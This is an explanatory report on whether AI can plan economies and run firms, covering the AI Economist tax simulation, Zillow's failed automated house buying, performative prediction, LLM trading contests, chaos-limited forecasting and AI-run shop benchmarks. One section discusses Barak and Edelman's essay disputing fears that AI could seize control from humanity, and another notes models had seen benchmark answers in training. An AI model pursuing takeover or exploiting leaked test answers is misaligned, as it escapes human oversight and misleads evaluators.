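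People also have reasons to hide what they know. A Soviet factory manager who admitted that the factory could produce more would get a higher target the following year. Economists have designed auctions and other schemes in which people do best by telling the truth, so Shalizi's claim that there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies is slightly too strong. But these schemes usually cover a single sale or allocation, and nobody has one for a whole economy. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2020) gives these incentives as a main reason to expect "digital socialism" to fail like its predecessor. The incentives limit planners' access to information, and better data analysis will only partly overcome that limit while the people supplying the data can change what they report.

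### The AI Economist

Governments also steer economies with taxes, which requires far less information than deciding what every factory makes. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaZero, to design a tax schedule for a small simulated economy.

The simulated workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Work takes effort, and some workers are more skilled than others. An AI planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own wellbeing under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best overall result. Because the workers and the planner keep adapting to each other, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes, then introduced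 taxes gradually.

One of the planner's scores multiplied total income by equality, where equality is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one worker earns everything. If four workers earn 10, 20, 30 and 40, total income is 100, equality is 0.67 and the score is 67. If they earn 18, 22, 26 and 30, total income falls to 96, but equality rises to 0.86 and the score to 83. The researchers chose this score, and a real electorate might well reject it.

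They compared the result with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For the highest incomes, it sets the tax rate at

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here g is the value society puts on an extra pound for the rich compared with an extra pound of public revenue, a is larger when there are fewer very high incomes, and e measures how much reported income falls when taxes rise. If g is 0, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 1/1.5, or 67%.

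In the first version of the paper, from 2020, the AI's taxes scored 16% higher than those set by the Saez formula. The simulated workers had also learned to reduce their total tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner therefore had to deal with people who react to policy, as any real government does.

But the workers could only react in ways the simulation allowed, so they could not emigrate, hire an accountant, start a company or vote the planner out. The researchers also tried the AI's taxes on online participants who played a simplified version for money. The 2020 paper reported that the taxes balanced equality and productivity to a similar degree as the Saez formula, and did better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. Most of the headline gain therefore seems to have depended on the simulated workers.

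Newer versions replace these workers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues gave each simulated worker a persona based on American census data, and another language model proposed the taxes. They report higher total welfare than under the Saez formula. *EconAgent* (2024) uses language models as the households in a simulated national economy. Language models can respond to more than a reward number, but a plausible persona does not guarantee realistic behaviour. Park and colleagues' simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings, which is a serious error in a model of how people respond to tax.

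### Planning inside firms

A great deal of planning already happens in market economies. Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. Shalizi relates that the Martian would report "large green areas interconnected by red lines" whether it was looking at the United States or the Soviet Union. Most employees get their tasks from a manager, and a factory's paint shop does not bid against its assembly line for electricity.

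In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski use Walmart's internal planning to argue for socialism. Walmart moves goods between thousands of shops and warehouses without an internal market, and its annual revenue exceeds the national income of many countries. This is good evidence that planning doesn't always fail above some modest size.

Walmart's planning is weaker evidence about whole economies, because Walmart can see what rival shops charge and what suppliers will accept, so it does not have to discover most of its prices itself. Its customers can also go elsewhere. Profit gives it a fairly clear measure of success, whereas a national planner has to decide how much a hospital is worth compared with a road. If a firm plans badly enough, it goes bankrupt and its competitors take over its customers.

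Economists who doubt that a computer could plan an economy are comparing it with a market, which combines the decisions of millions of people. A committee of human planners would face the same missing prices, dishonest reports and disputed values, and would calculate far more slowly. An inability to replace the market therefore wouldn't show that AI is worse at planning than people are. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument suggests that even without replacing the market, AI could change the economy by making firms larger.

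## Zillow's automated house buying

Zillow, an American property website, spent three and a half years using pricing software to help it buy houses, which it then repaired and resold. According to its annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*), Zillow's housing segment lost $881 million before tax that year, and the company decided to close the business, Zillow Offers. In *Zillow's House-Flipping Misadventure* (Mind Matters, 2021), the economist Gary Smith blames the failure on algorithms knowing less than homeowners do. But Zillow's managers also made choices that could have lost money with any pricing method.

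### How Zillow priced and bought homes

Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value, since 2006. In 2018 the company began buying homes in small trials in Phoenix and Las Vegas, charging sellers a fee of 5% to 9%, and it soon told investors to expect up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years (Fortune, 2022).

An owner who wanted to sell asked Zillow for an offer. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, a 2022 order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, recounts the next steps as described by shareholders who sued Zillow. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as an initial offer in some areas, without an expert.

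Zillow gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. The second figure is probably more relevant, because many owners who asked for an offer had not yet listed their homes. On a $400,000 house, that is about $29,000, and half of the errors for unlisted homes are larger. An expert's visit should have reduced the error, but Zillow also had to forecast the price three to six months ahead.

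Zillow wanted its average return per home to stay within 2% of breaking even. On a call with investors in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said the return had been 5.76% in the second quarter and it expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months, according to Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2* (2021).

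On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business, cut about a quarter of its staff and write down the value of its homes by $304 million. The Real Deal (2022) reports 2,000 job losses. Zillow warned that further losses could bring the total to $569 million, but its write-downs for the year came to $408 million, so its November forecast also seems to have been wrong, though this time it was too pessimistic.

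### Adverse selection

Smith's explanation is that owners know things about their homes that the buyer does not, and can refuse any offer that is too low. Economists call the result adverse selection.

Suppose a buyer makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $400,000. Its estimates are 5% too high for half the homes and 5% too low for the rest, so it offers $420,000 for 50 homes and $380,000 for the other 50. If every owner accepted, the buyer would pay $40 million for homes worth $40 million. But if only the owners with high offers accept, it pays $21 million for homes worth $20 million. It loses $20,000 on each home it buys, before fees and repairs, even though its estimates are right on average.

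More accurate estimates would reduce the loss, to $8,000 a home with errors of 2%. The buyer can also bid less. If it cuts every offer by 5%, its high offers fall to $399,000, which some owners will still accept to avoid months of viewings. It then roughly breaks even but buys fewer homes.

Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, so Zillow could easily have bought too many of the houses it had overvalued. Some of the information it lacked would also have been hard to collect. Mind Matters gives the example of two seemingly identical houses, one of which was the scene of a murder. The obstacle there is access, because the owner and the neighbours hold the information. Human buyers can face the same problem, which George Akerlof described in the used-car market in 1970.

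Adverse selection also cannot explain why Zillow's results changed so quickly. Owners could refuse low offers in the second quarter of 2021 too, and Zillow made money on those homes. Rising prices may have hidden the problem, since a buyer who overpays by 5% still gains if the market rises 10% before the resale.

### Why the losses came in 2021

Zillow itself blamed the housing market. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the November call that the company's forecasts had failed to keep up with rising prices in the first half of the year. Prices then rose much more slowly, and the forecasts were too high. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that annual growth in the number of sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3%.

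Managers were also in a hurry. Zillow was behind its competitor Opendoor and its own buying targets, and a senior executive called the situation a "code red", according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal report. The company responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up by offering well above what its algorithm and analysts estimated homes were worth.

The shareholders allege that these additions averaged 4% to 8% between about June and August. A later order in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), summarises them as up to 7% and adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Neither order decides whether the allegations are true. If they are, the extra payments were about as large as the 5% to 7% loss that Zillow expected on each home. Some increase may have been reasonable, since the models had been underestimating price growth, but it left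 no margin if that growth slowed.

A shortage of contractors added to Zillow's problems, though it does not explain why Zillow paid too much for homes. Zillow blamed the shortage on the labour market, while the shareholders say it cut contractors' pay until many refused the work. The shortage delayed repairs, which raised Zillow's costs and meant it had to forecast prices further ahead.

The evidence suggests that Zillow made a forecasting error, and that managers made it much more expensive by raising offers and buying quickly. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the business because it needed to be far larger to make a steady profit, and a similar error at 10 or 20 times the size could have endangered the whole company.

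### Opendoor and other rivals

Opendoor also used algorithms to buy and resell homes, and it stayed in business. It started a few years before Zillow, so it had more experience of which owners accept which offers. However, it lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and the housing market slowed. Buying homes was Opendoor's main business, whereas Zillow had a profitable website to protect, so Opendoor's survival is only weak evidence that its forecasts were better.

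Some competitors relied more on people. The head of RedfinNow, the home-buying arm of the property company Redfin, told The Real Deal (2021) that humans were "really good at" parts of the work. Another firm, Orchard, let staff take over when its system had too few comparable sales. Redfin still closed RedfinNow in November 2022, so human judgement was not enough to make the business safe.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

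Zillow's offers determined which homes it bought, and so which of its errors it paid for. A housing market is a reactive system, meaning that its members change their behaviour when they are predicted or managed.

The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this point in 1976, when he criticized models that human economists had built to advise governments. His argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But workers who come to expect higher prices ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas concluded that a pattern in past data may not hold once a government sets policy to exploit it.

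Perdomo and colleagues gave machine learning a precise version of the problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once people respond to that model. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a case z. A stable model is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

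Suppose a navigation app forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. Each day the app forecasts the delay it saw the day before:

- Mild reaction, delay = 30 − 0.5θ: 30 → 15 → 22.5 → 18.75 → … → 20
- Strong reaction, delay = 60 − 2θ: 21 → 18 → 24 → 12 → 36 → …

A forecast of 20 minutes is stable in both cases because it produces a 20-minute delay. Retraining leads to that forecast if drivers react mildly, but if they react strongly, a forecast that starts even one minute off swings further from 20 with each retraining.

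*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes. For squared error, as in the traffic example, γ/β is 1. Retraining therefore settles if a one-minute change in the forecast moves the real delay by less than a minute. If any of the assumptions fails, nothing guarantees that retraining will settle, though it still might.

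Sometimes no stable model exists. If a traffic app can show only "jammed" or "clear", and all drivers obey it, "jammed" empties the road and "clear" fills it, so both forecasts are wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a mathematical example. It also notes that a stable model need not be the best one, since a different model might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict.

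Retraining is also much slower for some systems than others. The app gets the result of its forecast within a day, while Zillow had to wait months for a home to sell. AlphaZero's opponents also adapted to it, but it could play millions of games against them.

### AI traders on the stock market

Stock markets give faster feedback, and traders look for patterns in each other's behaviour all the time. Researchers and companies have recently let language models trade there, sometimes with real money.

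Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, the best-known contest. In each of four competitions, eight leading models received $10,000 apiece and traded American technology stocks for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Some traded far too often. Under the same instructions, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades and xAI's Grok 4.20, which did best, made 158. A blog that followed 11 such contests found that the median model made a profit in only two.

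AI did better in other tests. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents trading live often beat a buy-and-hold strategy, but their results varied widely. One agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22%, depending on which language model it used. *StockBench* (2025), which replays several months of market data, found that most models struggled to beat buying and holding.

Luck explains much of this variation. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran the same model twice with only the random seed changed, and the returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models tested on 2026 data were only 8.7 points apart. A two-week contest is therefore weak evidence of which model is more skilful.

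A high return can also come from taking more risk. If the market rises 10% and a portfolio usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, a 15% return requires no skill at choosing stocks. Investors call the return that remains after adjusting for this kind of risk *alpha*. Wang replayed past American markets 91 times with six small and mid-sized models, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a similar test on Chinese shares, in which five of ten models beat the index. One returned 85% while the index returned 37%, but the best alpha was 0.2% and the other nine were negative.

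These tests leave out the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show that AI cannot beat the market. Business Standard points out that most professional fund managers don't beat it either.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a language model's trading profits disappear once others copy it, but evidence about other strategies suggests they would shrink. In 2016, the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting stock returns and found the returns were 58% lower after publication. News loses its value even faster. In Wang's 2026 data, a headline's remaining effect on the price was too small to detect an hour after it appeared. The trader who made a fortune on prediction markets with AI also ran short of easy profits.

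Some automated traders have kept their advantage for decades. The most famous is the Medallion fund, which the mathematician Jim Simons's firm runs with algorithms. The firm keeps the fund's methods secret, which makes them harder to copy, and has limited the fund's size, which makes its trades less likely to move prices against it.

### A problem for any large buyer or seller

A large investor's trades can move market prices, whereas someone investing $10,000 can usually treat those prices as fixed. When Zillow stopped its automated house buying, it tried to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors, and a sale that large can push prices down. People have had the same problem without AI. In 1979 and 1980 the Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought so much silver that they helped drive up its price, and they lost more than $1 billion when it collapsed.

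Reactive systems are therefore a barrier to any single large actor, and they hinder AI no more than people. AI can also notice and respond to changes faster. The barrier will probably persist as AI improves, because a better trading model stops being an advantage once competitors have one too.

AI could have a disadvantage if many firms relied on the same few models. Human house buyers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but firms that share a model may all overpay for the same kind of house. The trading contests are somewhat reassuring, since different models given identical instructions made very different decisions. Zillow, however, used one pricing system for thousands of homes, and its managers raised the offers in every city at once.

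## The argument that an AI chief executive would have little advantage

Zillow's software estimated house values, while its managers decided strategy, such as how fast to grow. Many people expect AI to take over calculations like pricing but doubt it would be much better than people at strategy. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one. They wrote to dispute the fear that AI could seize control from humanity, but most of their reasoning applies to any large organisation.

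### Barak and Edelman's premises

The argument starts by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. An engineer's goal in designing a bridge counts as short-term, because other people can test the design before anyone builds it. A chief executive's goal is long-term, because nobody can say with confidence whether a ten-year strategy is good until the firm has tried it.

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to predict. Complex weather models easily beat simple rules for the first few days of a forecast, but their advantage shrinks at longer ranges, and eventually they do no better than the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman think engineering, law and medicine require looking ahead over the periods where intelligence helps most, while corporate strategy requires looking further ahead.

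Barak and Edelman also say that comparing an AI with an unaided person is a mistake. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The human can use AI for any work that people can check. To do better, the AI chief executive would need strategies that it could not justify in terms of a goal such as revenue or market share. In chess, for example, a program can sacrifice its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of possible replies would explain. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such plans work outside games, and they doubt that a board would follow one on trust.

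Their last relevant premise is that a system learns little from training if it is rewarded only at the end of a task and rarely gets there. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will finish about 37% of 100-step tasks but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. AlphaZero could also return to an earlier position and try another move, which a firm cannot do.

The distinction between the two kinds of goal is not sharp. A reader of the essay objected that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter. Firms can also check a long strategy in stages. An airline that plans to open 50 routes will know within months whether it is filling seats on the first three.

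The premise about training has also weakened. A 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, cited by the writer Gwern Branwen in a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, found that the practice a task requires has a fixed part and a part that grows in proportion to the task's horizon, which is far slower than exponential growth. Language models also depend less on rewards because they start from human writing, though the day-long software jobs they now finish are far short of a ten-year plan.

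Chess raises a problem for the comparison between the two firms. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. The same could happen to a human chief executive. If the AI advisers were nearly always right, the firm would do best by following their advice, and AI would effectively be running it.

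### What the Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their claim about intelligence with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
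| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders score lower than doctors on cognitive tests but often earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

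But chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Running a larger firm involves more people and probably longer plans, so if the argument were right, we would expect scores to fall as firms get larger, or at least not to rise. The heads of the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers and judges.

The averages also reflect who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps people do it well. Medical schools select heavily for academic ability, whereas boards look for other qualities too. Suppose a board has 100 candidates but considers only the ten most charismatic, and charisma is unrelated to test scores. The highest scorer among 100 people is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the highest among ten is only 1.5. The board would therefore end up with a less intelligent chief executive than if it had considered all 100, even if intelligence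 were extremely useful in the job.

A better test would compare similar firms whose chief executives differ in intelligence. Barak and Edelman concede that companies might do better if they all hired cleverer people, but find this hard to believe given how much companies already pay chief executives. Even a good study of this kind would cover only the range of human ability, so it could not measure what a firm would gain from a chief executive who could read every contract and customer complaint.

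### Pinball and the prediction horizon

Barak and Edelman call large social systems "chaotic", meaning that small differences at the start lead to large ones later. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball to show how much chaos can limit prediction. He imagines a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is 5 cm.

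Suppose the ball is off its expected path by a tiny distance δ. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at an angle that is wrong by at least δ/R. The bounce doubles that error, and by the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least

2L × δ/R = (2 × 5/2) × δ = 5δ

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

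Other chaotic systems follow the same pattern. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows as δ₀e^(λt), it reaches the largest acceptable error Δ at time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow, and T is the prediction horizon. In pinball λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. With 2 cm as the largest acceptable error, the formula gives these horizons:

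| Error at the start | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 bounces |
| 0.0001 millimetres | 7.6 bounces |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 bounces |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because the number of predictable bounces depends on the logarithm of the starting error. Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision possible. That may be too pessimistic, but even a billionfold improvement would add only 13 bounces.

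Some systems may have a stricter limit. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a 1969 proposal by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that, in certain fluids, no improvement in measurement can extend predictions beyond a fixed time. This can happen if errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes eight days to grow from the size of a storm to the size of a continent, four days to grow to the size of a storm from the next smaller scale, two days for the step before that, and so on. However small the error is at first, it reaches the size of a continent within 16 days, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … never exceeds 16.

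Chaos still allows some forecasts. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages beyond about ten days, but those averages remain useful. A farmer cannot know whether it will rain on a particular day next July but can know that July is usually dry. In more complicated systems, the averages themselves can change unpredictably.

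Nobody has shown that a firm behaves like the pinball table. Barak and Edelman say they do not mean chaos in the full technical sense, and Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that claims about messy real systems are much harder to prove. The formula shows why better data might extend a business forecast only slightly, but we cannot use it to work out whether the horizon is a month or ten years. Like other limits on prediction, chaos could reduce AI's advantage over people but would not make AI worse than them.

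### Managing without long forecasts

Good pinball players can keep a ball in play for far more than 12 bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it predictably, which mostly keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. Branwen replies that this undermines the conclusion about skill, because players can score highly without predicting the ball's path far ahead.

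Frequent correction can replace a long forecast. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every third bounce, each time returning it to within 0.1 millimetres of the intended path. The error would grow to 0.1 × 5³ = 12.5 millimetres before the next nudge, which is less than the radius of a disk. The player could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces without predicting more than three at a time. Branwen gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems contain a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

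AI Impacts notes, in discussing whether anyone could control an unpredictable person, that corrections have to come faster than errors grow. A supermarket can change its prices every day and see the effect by evening, so an AI manager could correct many small mistakes. A car maker might wait five years to learn whether a new factory was a good idea. Faster thinking would not speed up the construction, so an AI manager would still be limited by its access to feedback.

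In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that people who react quickly can cancel out a small intervention, even if they are much less intelligent than whoever made it. For example, if an AI chief executive cuts prices to win customers, a rival can match the cut the same day.

A planner can also choose a course that doesn't depend on an unpredictable event, and another commenter in the same discussion suggests asking an AI for such plans. For example, a retailer that cannot tell which of three shop designs customers will prefer can open one of each, on short leases, before building 200. Trials like this cost money, and no trial can show how a merger will turn out. But finding cheap ways to keep options open is a skill, and an AI that could compare thousands of plans might be very good at it.

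Small advantages can also add up. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers the argument that many problems become so hard as they grow that even a much cleverer machine could solve only slightly larger ones, and would gain little from it. One reply is that good approximations are often enough. Finding the exact shortest route through a large number of cities is extremely hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

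Another reply is that a slight advantage at each step can decide the overall result. Branwen compares the rating of a leading 2016 chess program with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. Ignoring draws, the ratings imply that the program would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, if two firms start at the same size and one grows by 6% a year and the other by 5%, the first will be a third larger after 30 years.

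Compounding is a strong reply where a manager makes many similar decisions, such as setting prices or hiring staff, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. It is weaker for the few big decisions that can make or ruin a company. The advantage also shrinks if competitors use the same AI, though firms that kept human managers would fall behind.

AI also has advantages unrelated to foresight. Training a champion Go player takes at least 15 years, whereas anyone with the files can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Copies of an AI chief executive could attend every meeting in the company and share what they learned, while a human can attend only one at a time. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human chief executive can use the same copies as advisers. But the executive would still have to read their reports and approve their proposals, and a rival run by AI would avoid that delay.

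Heninger himself thinks Barak and Edelman go too far. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that doing as well as possible in a chaotic system can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find. But each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. The page also suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma could explain the Swedish scores. Heninger expects AI's advantage to be smaller than one might think but not close to zero, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. This seems the most reasonable reading of the argument from chaos.

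### The claim that no machine can model society

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), make a far stronger claim. Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a person, or even of a crow:

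1. To match human intelligence, engineers would have to reproduce the behaviour of the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To do that, they would need a mathematical model that predicts this behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. Therefore no machine can match human intelligence.

They argue on similar grounds that machines will never master conversation or social life. Smith told the University at Buffalo that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

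In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument using a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. If players start with £100, the four equally likely results after two tosses are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After many tosses, nearly everyone is close to zero, while the average across all possible players keeps growing. A process like this is *non-ergodic*, meaning that one individual's experience over time does not match the average across many individuals.

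Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are also non-ergodic, so the data a program learns from will never properly represent the situations in which it is later used, and good results in training don't guarantee that it will perform well in them. This is a real problem, as when the pandemic changed which patients the Epic sepsis program was monitoring.

Success is still possible without a guarantee. The coin gamble is non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it is too simple to represent real complex systems, but they also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation. No manager has a complete mathematical model of society, so running a firm well cannot require one. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, but AlphaZero at least shows that a program can surpass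 people at a difficult task without reproducing how their brains work.

Some of their predictions look much less plausible now. The earliest in the table is from Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019).

| What they said machines could not do | What machines have done |
|---|---|
| Master human dialogue in full generality (2019) | An AI interviewer has held two-hour conversations with people about their lives |
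| Master social interaction (2022) | Cicero has negotiated with people and done well at Diplomacy |
| Match the general cognitive performance of a crow (2022) | Language models write software, forecast elections and prove mathematical theorems |
| Cope with sequences of text absent from their training material (2026) | AI has proved conjectures that nobody had proved before |

These achievements do not strictly refute the claims. Landgrebe and Smith always accepted that machines could manage dialogue in restricted settings, Cicero was worse than people at persuasion, and a crow can find its own food. But words like "general" and "in full generality" make the claims very hard to test, because a machine could do most of a chief executive's job and still not meet such a standard.

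Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the tests that developers use to show progress. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Leading models scored only about 23% on a harder test with less risk of such leaks when it came out in 2025, compared with more than 70% on the original. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this gap reflects difficulty, and that flawed tests do not prove their thesis. Their objection is much weaker when nobody knows the answers yet, as in the live forecasting contests where AI has roughly matched superforecasters.

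### Ranking new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a test of this kind on business decisions. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and his co-authors chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The models and the human participants predicted which projects would raise the most, and the researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

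The language models, managers and investors all used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, making 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

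The first results column shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows the total raised by each forecaster's top five choices as a share of the total raised by the five most successful projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
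| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini clearly ranked the projects better than the managers did (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063), and that comparison favors AI because Gemini was picked after the results were known as the best of about 20 models, while the investor was the best of only three. The managers were about as good as the leading models at finding the biggest successes, which matter most to an investor. Projects raised from $10 to $481,926, so this measure depends heavily on a few of them.

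The researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, using only the models. The correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best. Models with greater general ability did not always do better. Claude models ranked near the bottom among the AIs in the main test despite strong scores on common benchmarks, and a small version of Google's Gemma did better than a larger one.

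Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Human judgement made the AI's ranking worse, which is some evidence against Barak and Edelman's picture of a human chief executive with AI advisers. But the researchers only merged two finished rankings. An investor who could question Gemini about its reasons might have improved the result.

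In other respects the results fit Barak and Edelman's argument. Kickstarter campaigns finish within weeks, so predicting their outcomes is a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, and they expect AI to do well at such goals. The results count more against the view that business judgement depends on experience a machine cannot have. Csaszar and colleagues point out that the task left out competitors' reactions and a firm's ability to carry out its own plans. Testing those would mean letting AI run a business and handle the results of its decisions, as a few shops have begun to do.

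## Shops run by AI agents

Besides predicting which products will sell, running a business involves ordering stock, haggling with suppliers and dealing with staff who turn up late. Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, has given all of this work to AI agents, first in a simulator and then in real shops. The agents are a small-scale version of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive, and they allow a rough comparison between the same work in a game-like setting and in the real world.

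### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and scores the model by its bank balance after a year. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. The site costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model also gets tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

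Andon Labs added difficulties to the simulator that it had encountered with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go bankrupt and customers demand refunds. But the simulator still scores the agent with a single number and lets a developer rerun the year as often as the budget allows, and these are the two features of games that looked hardest to replace in institutions.

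According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The table compares several leading models, from oldest to newest, with that figure.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | $11,182 | 18% |
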